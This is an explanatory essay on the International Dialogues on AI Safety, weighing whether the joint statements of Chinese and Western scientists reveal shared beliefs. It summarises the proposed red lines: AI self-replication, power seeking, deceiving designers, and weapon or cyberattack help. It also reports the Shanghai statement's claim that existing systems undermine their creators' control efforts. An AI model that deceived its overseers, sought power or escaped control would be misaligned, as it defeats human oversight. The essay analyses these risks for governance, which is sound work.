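# What the International Dialogues on AI Safety Show About Shared Beliefs Between Chinese and Western Scientists

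## The five dialogues and the question they raise

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are invitation-only meetings at which scientists from China and Western countries discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and sign a joint statement about them. The first took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Meetings in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London followed, and each produced a statement in English and Chinese. Computer scientists form the core of the group, which also includes specialists in law, policy and diplomacy, and none of the participants negotiates for a government.

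The meetings matter because the United States and China lead the world in building AI and get on badly. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for people who organise such events, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) argued that the two countries are unlikely to cooperate on safety or share information about it unless someone makes an effort to bring them together. A few months earlier, Chinese and Western experts had already signed the same open statements on AI risk, circulated by two American non-profits, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. But people asked to sign an open letter can only accept or refuse a finished text, while the signatories at IDAIS meet in person for days and write the text together.

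### Conveners and organisers

Four scientists convened the first meeting. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which researches provably beneficial AI systems. Ya-Qin Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu and the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). All four were still taking part at the London meeting in April 2026.

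The press release for the first meeting, CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), lists three aims: to build a shared understanding of the risks from advanced AI, to inform talks between governments, and to prepare for further cooperation. The conveners therefore did not assume that a shared understanding already existed.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation based in Berkeley, ran the first meeting with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation, according to its *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who worked with FAR.AI on that event, then founded the Safe AI Forum, which has organised every meeting since. The Forum began in 2023 as a project legally and financially under FAR.AI. The two organisations began to separate in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's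 *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, and *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced that the separation was complete. They remain linked through Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, who sits on the Forum's board in a personal capacity.

Heide also co-wrote the guide for organisers with two others. It came out on the same day as the first IDAIS statement, so it is a good source for how one of the founders thought such a meeting should work. In it, for example, Guest and colleagues advised organisers to look for funders without a strong party allegiance or a known stance towards either country. They had in mind the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain discussed nuclear arms control from 1957 onwards. The conferences lost credibility in the United States because much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom many Americans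 thought too friendly to communism. The Packard Foundation, an American charitable foundation, is one known funder of IDAIS. Its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues.

### The risks under discussion

The meetings repeatedly address two kinds of danger. One is misuse, the deliberate harmful use of an AI system, for instance to attack a hospital's computers or to design a pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by Bengio and other contributors, defines misuse similarly. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the term covers cases in which someone intentionally uses AI to cause harm or for criminal purposes.

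Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It comes from the system's own behaviour, such as misleading its developers about what it is doing or copying itself to computers they cannot reach, and nobody needs to intend harm for it to happen.

A scientist may expect criminals to do great damage with AI and still think that AI escaping human control is unrealistic. Signing a statement about cyberattacks is therefore weak evidence of what the scientist thinks about loss of control.

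In the dialogues, a red line is a behaviour or capability that an AI system must never show. At Ditchley Park the signatories asked governments to define such lines and to require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, but they did not list any themselves until they met in Beijing five months later. The lines they chose there concerned both dangers.

### The five meetings

| Meeting | Date | Place | Hosts | Subject |
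|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | Ditchley Park | FAR.AI, CHAI, Ditchley Foundation | Risks from advanced AI in general |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Enforcing the red lines; preparing for emergencies |
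| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems and escape from human control |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse with the help of AI |

Published dates differ for two of the meetings. The organisers' list, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, dates Oxford to 31 October 2023, but CHAI released the statement that day; Tsinghua AIR dates the meeting itself to 18–20 October. For Venice, IDAIS and Meaghan Tobin, who covered the meeting for *The New York Times*, give 5–8 September, while FAR.AI's announcement gives 6–8 September. The London dates come from Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), which reproduces the whole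 statement in both languages. London was the fifth dialogue, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), and remains the latest as of early December 2026.

The subjects of the dialogues form a sequence until London. The participants named red lines in Beijing, discussed how to enforce them in Venice, and in Shanghai took up deception, which was already on the Beijing list. In London they wrote mainly about what criminals, terrorists and lone individuals could do with AI, and mentioned loss of control as a danger further ahead.

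The meetings have alternated between Europe and China, and none has taken place in the United States. Guest and colleagues had recommended neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland, because a venue can give one side a symbolic advantage. Alternating addresses the same concern by letting each side host in turn.

The hosts are themselves involved in the field. Russell founded CHAI, and Yao is dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The Shanghai AI Laboratory develops AI, and its director, Zhou Bowen, attended the meeting it co-hosted. The central government and the city of Beijing both fund the Beijing Academy of AI. In 2023, Guest and colleagues counted the academy among the leading developers of advanced models and added that the United States arguably had no equivalent. A Chinese partner of that kind can help bring senior officials to the meetings.

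### How a meeting runs

The Beijing meeting shows the usual order of events most clearly. On the first day, the participants presented their research plans, discussed possible forms of regulation and agreed on a statement. On the second day, they took the statement to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI wrote in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about it. This is an organiser's impression of its own event, and FAR.AI did not name the officials.

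The Venice dialogue followed the same pattern over three days. The opening sessions covered early-warning thresholds, government institutes for AI safety, ways to verify what developers and states claim, and international governance. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the participants wrote their statement in the first half of the programme and then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state. The guests included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, took part remotely. In Shanghai the scientists again finished their technical discussions first and then presented the text to senior Chinese officials and executives of Chinese technology companies.

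The hosts describe no such presentation at the other two meetings. The Oxford text still had an obvious official audience, because CHAI released it just before the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments in Britain. According to Tsinghua University, the London participants drafted and signed their declaration over the three days of the meeting.

Outsiders can read the statement and a short account by the hosts, but not the discussion that led to them. Guest and colleagues favoured this kind of privacy and recommended the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they have heard but may not reveal who said it, so that people can speak freely. They wanted facilitators to encourage a joint search for the truth and discourage bargaining. If a group got stuck, they suggested splitting it into smaller working groups, which might make it easier to find a position everyone could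 share. This is general advice to organisers and does not show how any particular IDAIS session went. Because the discussions are private, a reader of the finished text cannot tell whether a given sentence was common ground from the start, whether some participants persuaded the others of it, or whether it was just wording that nobody objected to.

Attendees do not have to sign the statements. More than 20 experts came to Ditchley Park, but only some of them signed the statement, as Tsinghua AIR noted when it published the text.

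Diplomats call such talks Track II dialogues, meaning unofficial conversations between people from different countries who do not negotiate for their governments. Guest and colleagues adopt the standard definition, "unofficial, informal interaction between members of adversarial groups or nations" that might help to resolve a conflict. Participants may have close contacts in government, but everyone understands that they speak in a personal capacity and commit neither their employer nor their state. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes such talks as a way to explore ideas that official, or Track I, diplomats cannot or will not discuss in public. It places the Oxford and Beijing statements in this category and credits Track II work with informing later negotiations between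 governments.

### What people infer from the signatures

Scientists from rival countries signed the same text at the dialogues, so readers might infer that they share beliefs about AI risk. Some participants have come close to drawing that inference themselves. Silicon UK quoted Toby Ord, an Oxford University researcher who attended the Beijing meeting, as reporting "remarkable agreement" there on AI safety and on the red lines.

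Guest and colleagues had explained beforehand why a public statement could be useful. If developers and officials in each country believe that the other side does not care about AI safety, they may decline to take precautions because they assume their rivals will not take them either. A statement signed by American and Chinese experts would weaken that assumption by making it widely known that experts in both countries are worried. The three also hoped that repeated meetings would create an international network of experts, or "epistemic community", like the one they believed had helped bring about nuclear arms control.

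Zhang has gone further, saying after the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a credible reference when writing policies and regulations. However, he is one of the conveners, and he did not point to a particular policy. Even if he is right, officials can use a recommendation without asking whether the people who made it agree on the facts.

Guest and colleagues expected a statement to show that some experts in both countries are worried, and a handful of sincere signatures from each country would be enough to show that. The simple inference is that the signatories also share beliefs about AI risk. This would mean that they agree on how AI systems come to deceive people or escape control, how likely this is, and what would count as evidence for it. The difference matters in practice because two governments may both adopt a rule against AI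 systems that deceive their developers, and their scientists may then look at the same test result and disagree about whether the system deceived anyone.

There are three objections to the larger claim. The participants may have been sympathetic to the message before they arrived, since the organisers chose whom to invite and the guests chose whether to come. They signed as individuals, so their signatures do not establish what their institutions or governments believe. They may also have agreed more on what to do than on what is true.

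## When signing the same statement is evidence of the same belief

A scientist may sign a joint statement because they believe every sentence of it, or only because they want the policy it recommends, trust the colleagues who drafted it, or don't want to be the one who delays it. A signature is evidence of belief only to the extent that belief is more likely than these other motives to lead someone to sign.

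Shared belief here means agreed knowledge, that is, claims about how the world works that each member of a group holds true and can support by standards the group shares. Two people can both fear AI, or want the same law, without sharing such knowledge. Political scientists and philosophers have studied how groups of experts come to share knowledge, and how they can seem to share it when they don't. Most of this work was about other subjects, such as whaling, the ozone layer and nuclear fallout.

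### Four marks of an epistemic community

Guest and colleagues hoped that repeated meetings would create an "epistemic community". John Ruggie, a scholar of international relations, used the term in 1975 for people who share a whole way of looking at social reality. Haas (1992), introducing a special issue of *International Organization*, narrowed it to a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy.

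By this definition, the members share four things. They share values, which give them a reason to act. They share causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their field and how different policies would affect them. They share notions of validity, which are the criteria they set for themselves for weighing and checking knowledge. They also share a policy enterprise, a set of practices they direct at particular problems because they believe this will make people better off.

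A reader of a joint statement can see some of these much better than others.

| What members share | What a joint statement lets a reader see |
|---|---|
| Values | Usually something, because signatories tend to name what they want to protect |
| Causal beliefs | Only as much as the sentences about causes spell out, and there may be few of them |
| Tests of validity | Almost nothing, unless the signatories describe what evidence would settle a question |
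| Policy enterprise | A good deal, because recommendations express it directly |

Causal beliefs and tests of validity are hard to see, but they distinguish experts from campaigners. According to Haas, interest groups and social movements share values but not a causal understanding of the problem. Economists, as a profession, use similar causal reasoning but have no common moral purpose. A school within economics, such as the Keynesians, may have both and so count as an epistemic community. AI researchers in general would be a profession in Haas's sense. The IDAIS signatories could be an epistemic community or an unusually well-qualified interest group, and they might make the same recommendations either way.

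Haas suggests that an epistemic community can be distinguished from an interest group over time. If anomalies undermined the community's causal beliefs, its members would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. Nobody can apply this test on the day of the signing, and it is hard to apply later because, as Haas also observes, ties within the group strengthen members' commitment and inhibit them from recanting. A scientist who signs a second or third statement may still find the evidence convincing, or may find it awkward to stop.

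One passage in the same article supports quickly inferring shared beliefs from signatures. Haas writes that when people in different countries work together on a common policy agenda and no material interest binds them, their collaboration strongly suggests a transnational epistemic community. The IDAIS signatories come from rival countries, which seems to fit this description, but the condition about material interests is hard to meet. AI safety researchers stand to gain in any country whose government spends more on the field, whether or not they agree about how AI systems become dangerous.

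To identify members' beliefs, Haas recommended a slow method that does not rely on joint statements. The researcher collects the members' early publications, testimony to legislatures, speeches, biographical accounts and interviews, and works out from these what each member believes about cause and effect. Where a field uses mathematical models, the researcher can check whether the members' models contain the same key variables and equations. Early publications are especially useful because they show what someone thought before the group had much chance to influence them.

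Such a community may be looser than the definition implies. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, from the same special issue, found that the nuclear arms control experts whom Guest and colleagues took as their model were several factions with some common ground against shared rivals. If so, experts can change policy between hostile states without agreeing on much, and a group's influence is poor evidence of its unity. Systematic research on this is limited. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observed that the idea had hardly developed since 1992 and that most studies had looked narrowly at groups of scientists.

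### Accepting a claim without believing it

Even when a statement contains a clear sentence about causes, signing it shows public commitment to that sentence, which is different from believing it. Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) explains the difference by drawing on two other philosophers, Margaret Gilbert and K. Brad Wray.

Gilbert treats a group's belief as a joint commitment in which the members agree to let a claim stand as the group's position. They should then endorse the claim when they take part in the group's activities and defend it in public when they represent the group, but they need not believe it as individuals. Gilbert rejects the more obvious theory that a group believes something when most of its members do and they all know this about one another. Suppose two committees have the same members, and the first reaches a view after some discussion. It would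 be odd to conclude that the second committee now holds that view too.

Wray argued that this attitude is acceptance rather than belief. Belief is involuntary and comes with a feeling that the claim is true. People accept a claim by deciding to take it for granted in their reasoning, often because doing so serves a goal. A person's beliefs usually change only in response to evidence, but a group may drop a position because another one would serve its purposes better.

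Acceptance is an ordinary part of science and need not be dishonest. In the eighteenth century, many scientists explained heat as the movement of an invisible fluid, caloric. Miller recounts that some thought the fluid was real and others treated it as a useful device, yet they all reasoned with it and could work together.

IDAIS meetings fit Gilbert's description well. Anyone who helped write the statement and present it to officials will probably defend it, including sentences they would have worded differently or left out. So a signatory's later praise for the statement is weaker evidence of their own beliefs than it seems, at least when they speak on behalf of the dialogues. A technical paper that the same person wrote for other purposes, and that relies on the same causal claim, is much better evidence. Still, some attendees at Ditchley Park did not sign, which shows that signing was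 a choice.

### The same rule for different reasons

In the mid-1990s the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a related kind of agreement, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a rule or an action without settling why it is right. In one of his examples, people support the same law protecting endangered species for different reasons. One believes human beings have duties towards nature, another thinks ecosystems need the species to stay stable, and a third thinks an obscure plant might one day yield a medicine. Sunstein thought that judges on the same court make such agreements all the time, and that they let people with deep disagreements live under common rules.

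Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and co-authors in Britain and China applied the idea to AI in 2020, in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*. They were optimistic about cooperation between East Asia and the West, partly because they thought misunderstandings damaged trust more than fundamental disagreements did. They also argued that people with different abstract values can sometimes still agree on practical questions.

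People with different beliefs can support the same rule, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a treaty. But the more easily they can agree on it, the less we can infer about their beliefs from their signatures. For example, one signatory might support a rule that AI systems must never deceive their developers because they expect training to produce systems that hide their aims. Another might think this far-fetched and worry about fraud, and a third might mainly want the public to trust the technology.

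If a system gave a false answer because it had learned that testers reward that answer, the first signatory would want to know whether it was pursuing an aim of its own, and the second might ask whether anyone had lost money. People can therefore sincerely sign the same prescription, a sentence about what someone should do, without sharing any belief about causes. A specific empirical statement leaves less room for such differences.

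### Geneticists and atomic radiation in 1956

The clearest historical case concerns fallout from atomic bombs. In the mid-1950s the US National Academy of Sciences asked a committee of sixteen, most of them geneticists, to assess the genetic effects of radiation. In 1956 the committee told the public that even very small doses could injure hereditary material, that nearly all detectable mutations were harmful, and that the damage was roughly proportional to the total number of mutations. John Beatty's *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) reconstructs how the committee weighed the benefits of consensus against an accurate report of its disagreements.

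*Of Epistemes and Insects* recounts the committee's main dispute as James Crow, a committee member, recalled it in 1987. Some members wanted to estimate the danger with the genetic load argument, associated with J. B. S. Haldane and Hermann Muller, who was also on the committee. According to this argument, a harmful mutation stays in the population until its carriers die early or fail to have children. A mildly harmful mutation survives longer and reaches more people, so it may do as much total damage as a severe one. Geneticists could therefore estimate the total harm from the number of new mutations, without knowing what each one does.

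Many of Crow's colleagues objected that this measured human welfare by Darwinian fitness, which they found misleadingly simple. Muller saw the difficulty but knew no other way to estimate the effects of all mutations into the distant future. The committee compromised by including the argument alongside other considerations.

Philosophers describe the hidden disagreement slightly differently. According to Miller, the report masked major disputes about the safe ranges of radiation. Dellsén writes in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that the experts agreed on key matters, such as the probable number of mutations from a given dose, but concealed how far they differed over the uncertainty and the method of calculation. Crow's recollection fits Dellsén's account better. The committee did, however, tell readers that geneticists differed over exact numerical values. It also explained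 that, as in the agreements Sunstein describes, they reached the same conclusion for different reasons, some thinking of handicapped children in the next generation and others of slight harm to many people over a hundred generations.

Miller reports that Beatty found two reasons for the members to play down the rest. They feared that physicists would claim authority over radiation safety if geneticists looked divided, and they thought that the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty. The blog post *Masking Expert Disagreement* quotes a more general point from the same study. Experts with a good record on public questions can argue in the open because they can point to that record, but those with "no track record to appeal to" may need to look united to win the public's confidence. Scientists who warn about loss of control are in the second position, since the catastrophes they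 fear have not happened. This gives them a motive to appear united, though it is not evidence that they have hidden anything.

Beatty could see how the committee reached its advice because the Academy had kept a transcript of the meetings. Outsiders have no such transcript of the private discussions at IDAIS.

Hiding disagreement may also defeat its own purpose. Dellsén argues that when experts openly disagree about some questions, outsiders have more reason to trust them on the questions where they agree. Let C mean that the experts have reached a consensus on one claim, J that the evidence justifies this claim, and D that they disagree about other claims in the same field. With the bar read as "given", the result is:

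P(J | C and D) > P(J | C) exactly when P(D | C and J) > P(D | C and not J)

Open disagreement about other matters strengthens a consensus if it is more common among experts whose consensus is justified than among experts whose consensus is not. Dellsén thinks it usually is. A group that has agreed on an unjustified claim probably agrees too easily, so it would probably agree on most other things as well, whereas a group that argues about a great deal and still agrees on one claim presumably has a higher standard for agreement.

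The argument has limits that matter for IDAIS. Dellsén applies it only to questions with a discoverable answer, so it may not extend to moral claims, and only to consensus and disagreement within the same field of expertise. Within those limits, a joint statement would be better evidence for its other claims if it also listed the questions on which the signatories disagreed. If they have removed every disputed sentence, outsiders can't judge how hard it was to agree.

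### When a consensus rests on knowledge

Although experts can agree without shared knowledge, Miller thinks their consensus can be evidence of it when knowledge is the best explanation for the consensus. Other explanations have to fail first. The experts may have been right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped watch. They may share a bias that hides their mistake. Or they may have agreed for practical reasons and would have done so even if the claim were false, as Miller thinks the geneticists did. Three conditions make these explanations less likely, and each can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

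Social calibration requires that the parties mean the same thing by their key terms and use the same standards of evidence. Miller's example of failure is the 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo. Saul Halfon had argued that delegates could agree there because terms such as "women's empowerment" and "reproductive rights" remained open to interpretation, which let different communities act as if they agreed. Parties can be socially calibrated without agreeing on everything. Physicists dispute what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they all use the same mathematics to describe quantum states, and their consensus extends as far as that mathematics and the predictions they draw from it. AI safety has no comparable formalism for terms such as "deception" or "control", so scientists who sign a sentence containing those words may mean different things by them, and readers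 can't tell from the sentence whether they do.

Miller's condition of apparent consilience of evidence requires that varied lines of evidence all seem to support the claim. The evidence must come from different methods with different background assumptions, as when the same pattern appears under several kinds of microscope. The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered when another person's agreement counts as evidence. If a hundred people believe something because a guru told them, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word. Goldman concluded that a second person's agreement carries weight only if they would be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. That can happen when two people run separate experiments, or when one hears the claim from the other and examines it critically.

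Social diversity requires that people with different backgrounds and interests share the consensus. Miller defends this requirement with a thought experiment. Suppose many kinds of study all find that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and we then learn that tobacco companies paid for all of them. The evidence looked varied, but the companies' funding now explains the consensus better than knowledge does. To rule out that explanation, we would want agreement from researchers without such funding, and from non-smokers as well as smokers.

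Having signatories from rival countries clearly adds diversity. A Chinese reader may suspect that American warnings about AI are a ploy to slow China down, and an American reader may suspect that Chinese warnings are a ploy to slow America down. Signatures from both countries make either suspicion less plausible. But signatories from different countries can still share a bias, for example if they all worried about AI before they met or all work in a field that benefits from the worry.

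People from two countries can sign the same sentence and still judge evidence by different standards. Checking for this is more important when they differ in language and training.

A better argument is that scientists in the two countries have different evidence. In the nineteenth century, French physicists preferred abstract mathematics and English ones preferred mechanical models. More recently, American and Italian physicists have differed in how they interpret data on gravitational waves. So scientists in different countries sometimes work in different ways, and when they do, their agreement may combine separate lines of evidence. Miller accepts this but calls nationality a mere proxy, since different groups do not always use different methods. If a scientist in Beijing and another in Berkeley both became worried after reading the same paper, they have only one line of evidence between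 them. Signatures don't show whether researchers in the two countries test the risks in different ways, so finding out would require examining their research.

The signatories' varied motives don't guarantee that what they agree on is true, either. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, most doctors believed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. The error persisted for several unrelated reasons, including the prestige of a scientist who seemed to have refuted the bacterial explanation, a plausible theory that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and drug companies' interest in selling antacids. Miller adds that groups with many interests are almost certain to agree on something occasionally.

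Wide agreement is also easier to produce than it looks. If each of 100 people independently has a 95% chance of believing a claim, the chance that all of them believe it is less than 1%, but the chance that at least 90 do is about 99%. These odds are the same whether the 95% comes from evidence or from bias. A list of signatories leaves out the few dissenters one would expect even in a real consensus, because people who disagree don't sign.

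If the agreement failed these conditions, the claims in the IDAIS statements could still be true. As Miller stresses, the experts may have excellent reasons for them. An outsider would have to examine those reasons, because the agreement itself would add nothing to them.

### An illustrative calculation

Goldman's test for whether a claim is true can also be used to judge whether a belief is widespread. The test then compares how likely the signatures would be if the belief were widespread with how likely they would be if it were not. Bayes' theorem shows how much difference the choice of participants makes. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

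Start with a 50% chance that a certain belief about AI risk is widespread among Chinese AI scientists. Then several of them sign a statement that expresses it. Suppose that such signatures are 95% likely if the belief is widespread and 5% likely if it is not. The new probability is:

(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.95

The signatures have turned an open question into near certainty. Now suppose that the organisers invite people who are already sympathetic. Even if the belief is rare among Chinese AI scientists in general, a careful organiser can find enough of them to fill the seats, so the signatures become 80% likely when the belief is not widespread:

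(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5) ≈ 0.54

In this second case, the signatures are just as sincere, but they provide almost no evidence because an outside observer would have expected them either way. How close IDAIS comes to this case depends on how its organisers chose the participants.

If statements from five meetings each provided independent evidence this weak, the probability would rise to about 70%. But if the same organisers used the same contacts to find participants for each meeting, the statements would not be independent, and the probability would stay closer to 54%.

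Signing the same statement would be stronger evidence of shared belief if the signers had something to lose by it. Haas mentions atmospheric scientists who stuck to their scientific beliefs even though these went against the immediate economic needs of the company that employed them. People seldom do that for a claim they merely find convenient, so their agreement is hard to explain unless they believe it.

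Selection matters much less for the weaker claim that some senior scientists in both countries hold the belief. If this were false, at least one country would have no senior scientists who held the belief. The organisers could not have invited any from that country, and every senior signatory from there would have signed without believing. If the chance of their all doing so is only 5%, and the starting probability is again 50%, the signatures raise the claim's probability to 95%, however selective the invitations were.

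The weaker claim still faces the problem that people can accept a statement without believing it. Assuming a 20% chance that a whole national group would sign a sentence none of its senior members believed, its probability falls to about 83%. That chance should be lower for a plain sentence about causes than for a recommendation, which people can support for many reasons. It should be even lower if some of the signatories had made the same claim in their own research before they were invited.

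## What the five statements claim and what they recommend

Most sentences in the IDAIS statements are recommendations, which are weaker evidence of belief than claims about the world. The rest are empirical claims about the present or past, forecasts, and a few value judgements.

| Kind of sentence | Examples |
|---|---|
| Empirical claim | People can easily get past developers' safety filters (Oxford). The science needed to control very advanced AI does not exist yet (Venice). |
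| Forecast | AI may pose an existential risk in the coming decades (Oxford). Non-state actors will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year (London). |
| Value judgement | Governments' first joint efforts on AI safety are laudable (Venice). |
| Prescription | No AI system should be able to copy itself without human approval (Beijing). Governments should require screening of orders for synthetic DNA (London). |

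The signatories seldom gave a value judgement its own sentence. In one sentence, the Venice signatories both praised governments' efforts and demanded that they continue. Other judgements depend on a single word. The Beijing signatories wrote that no AI system should "unduly increase its power and influence", which leaves each of them to decide what increase would be undue.

The table below gives the number of claims and prescriptions in the statements. A sentence counts as a prescription if any part of it recommends something or calls it necessary, or if it only explains a measure that the signatories recommend. All other sentences, including forecasts, count as claims. The count leaves out headings, footnotes and the opening line of the London text, which appears again later in that text.

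| Statement | Sentences | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | 22 | 5 | 23% |
| Beijing, 2024 | 29 | 3 | 10% |
| Venice, 2024 | 61 | 13 | 21% |
| London, 2026 | 66 | 30 | 45% |

The Shanghai statement is left out because the organisers' summary and a few quoted sentences are not enough to classify the whole text. Another reader might classify two or three borderline sentences in each statement differently, but Beijing would still have the smallest share and London the largest.

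The signatories made more recommendations than claims, by a wide margin in Beijing and only slightly in London. This is partly because they were writing to governments, which want to know what to do. Scientists who agree on the background also may not bother to spell it out. A count gives every sentence the same weight, but one specific claim about existing AI systems can reveal more about shared belief than twenty recommendations.

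### Warnings about future systems

The Oxford statement, which CHAI published in full, makes its five claims in one paragraph. Two are at least partly about systems that existed in 2023. The signatories wrote that malicious users could easily bypass developers' safety filters, and that AI systems already produced convincing misinformation and might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. The other three claims are forecasts. The signatories wrote that future systems may escape human control altogether, and that even aligned systems, which do what their designers intend, could destabilise or disempower existing institutions. Taking these risks together, they concluded that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades".

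The claim about safety filters, which concerns misuse, was easy to test because anyone with access to a chatbot could try to get past them. On loss of control, however, the signatories offered only forecasts. The English wording of these is very permissive, since a scientist can sign a sentence with "may" in it whether they put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1% or 50%.

The scientists were much more specific about what they wanted. They called on governments to register AI models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. They wanted independent auditors to examine developers' security and the safety of their models. They also wanted developers to give regulators their predictions of how their systems will behave, so that regulators could check how well developers understand those systems.

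CHAI's press release also quotes the four conveners, all of whom make recommendations. Zhang called for heavy investment in safety research and Yao for global cooperation. Bengio wanted developers to show that their approach is safe before they train or deploy a system, and Russell added that developers who can't do so should not be allowed to build one. These recommendations are compatible, but a government could easily adopt Zhang's and ignore Russell's.

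Five months later, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), written in Beijing, listed the behaviours and capabilities its signatories wanted to rule out.

| Red line | What the signatories wanted to rule out |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system that can copy or improve itself without a person's explicit approval and help, or create new systems at least as able as itself |
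| Power seeking | Actions by a system that unduly increase its power and influence |
| Assisting weapon development | A system that substantially increases people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or that violates the biological or chemical weapons conventions |
| Cyberattacks | A system that can carry out cyberattacks autonomously and cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm |
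| Deception | A system that can consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines |

The signatories offered almost no evidence for these rules. The statement's three claims are that unsafe AI may pose catastrophic or even existential risks within our lifetimes, that these risks could grow greatly as AI approaches or surpasses human intelligence, and that coordination between scientists and governments helped to avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. None of them describes an AI system that existed in March 2024. The signatories wanted researchers to develop tests for the red lines "prior to there being a meaningful risk of them being crossed", so they apparently thought there was still time.

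The lack of evidence that these dangers have arrived makes the Beijing signatures hard to interpret, though it doesn't mean the rules are bad, since a rule can address a future danger. The deception line, for example, makes sense if tests are the main way to find out whether a system is dangerous and a system might defeat them. But its wording covers any system that makes its designers misunderstand it, even one with no aims of its own, such as an erratic system that keeps passing tests by accident.

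The Venice signatories said more about what experts believe. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) opens by observing that AI is moving closer to matching and surpassing human intelligence. The signatories then write that "experts agree" such systems are likely within the coming decades, and that many expect them imminently. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* quotes the passage.

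This is a claim about what experts think, so it could be true even if no such system ever arrives. A signatory could accept it as a fair summary of expert opinion while privately expecting human-level AI to take a century. The signatories cited no survey. They also recommended that states agree on preparations for advanced AI "regardless of their development timescale", so a person could support the preparations without accepting the forecast.

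The Venice signatories themselves wrote that "we have not yet developed the necessary science" to control advanced AI systems. This is the most informative claim in the text because they explained part of it. They wrote that testing can reveal risks but gives only a coarse understanding of a model and cannot guarantee that an advanced system is safe. They added that AI systems may increasingly interact with one another and with users in complex ways, which could create risks that are hard to predict. A scientist who thinks that thorough testing before release is enough would have to sign several sentences they disagree with.

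The passage also shows some of the standards by which the signatories would judge evidence, which joint statements rarely do. In Beijing they wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross the red lines, and gave "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs" as examples of acceptable methods. Six months later in Venice, they asked for a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that a system's design is safe. They didn't specify how safe a system must be, or what developers should do if the scientific community is divided.

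In the same section of the Venice statement, the signatories wrote that to put their proposal into practice, "we need to build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines". This is directly relevant to whether their signatures show shared belief. They may have meant consensus in the wider field rather than among themselves. Either way, they didn't regard the matter as settled, although they had published a consensus statement on red lines in March.

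### Claims about existing systems

The Shanghai statement of July 2025 makes a much stronger claim. According to the organisers' summary on FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the signatories emphasised that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and supported this with examples and case studies.

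A system has the capability to undermine its creators' control if it can do so, for instance when a tester instructs it to, and the propensity if it tends to do so in some circumstances without being told. Anyone who signs the sentence accepts that at least some existing systems have both. Experiments can support or refute this claim, unlike the red line on deception, so a scientist who thought the published experiments were badly designed would have a good reason not to sign.

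Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, identified this sentence as the main new element. It said that earlier IDAIS statements had put the risks largely in the future and that the new wording suggested greater urgency. Concordia AI also saw the meeting as a sign of growing consensus between leading Chinese and international experts about extreme risks. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, took part in the meeting and signed the statement, so this is an insider's interpretation.

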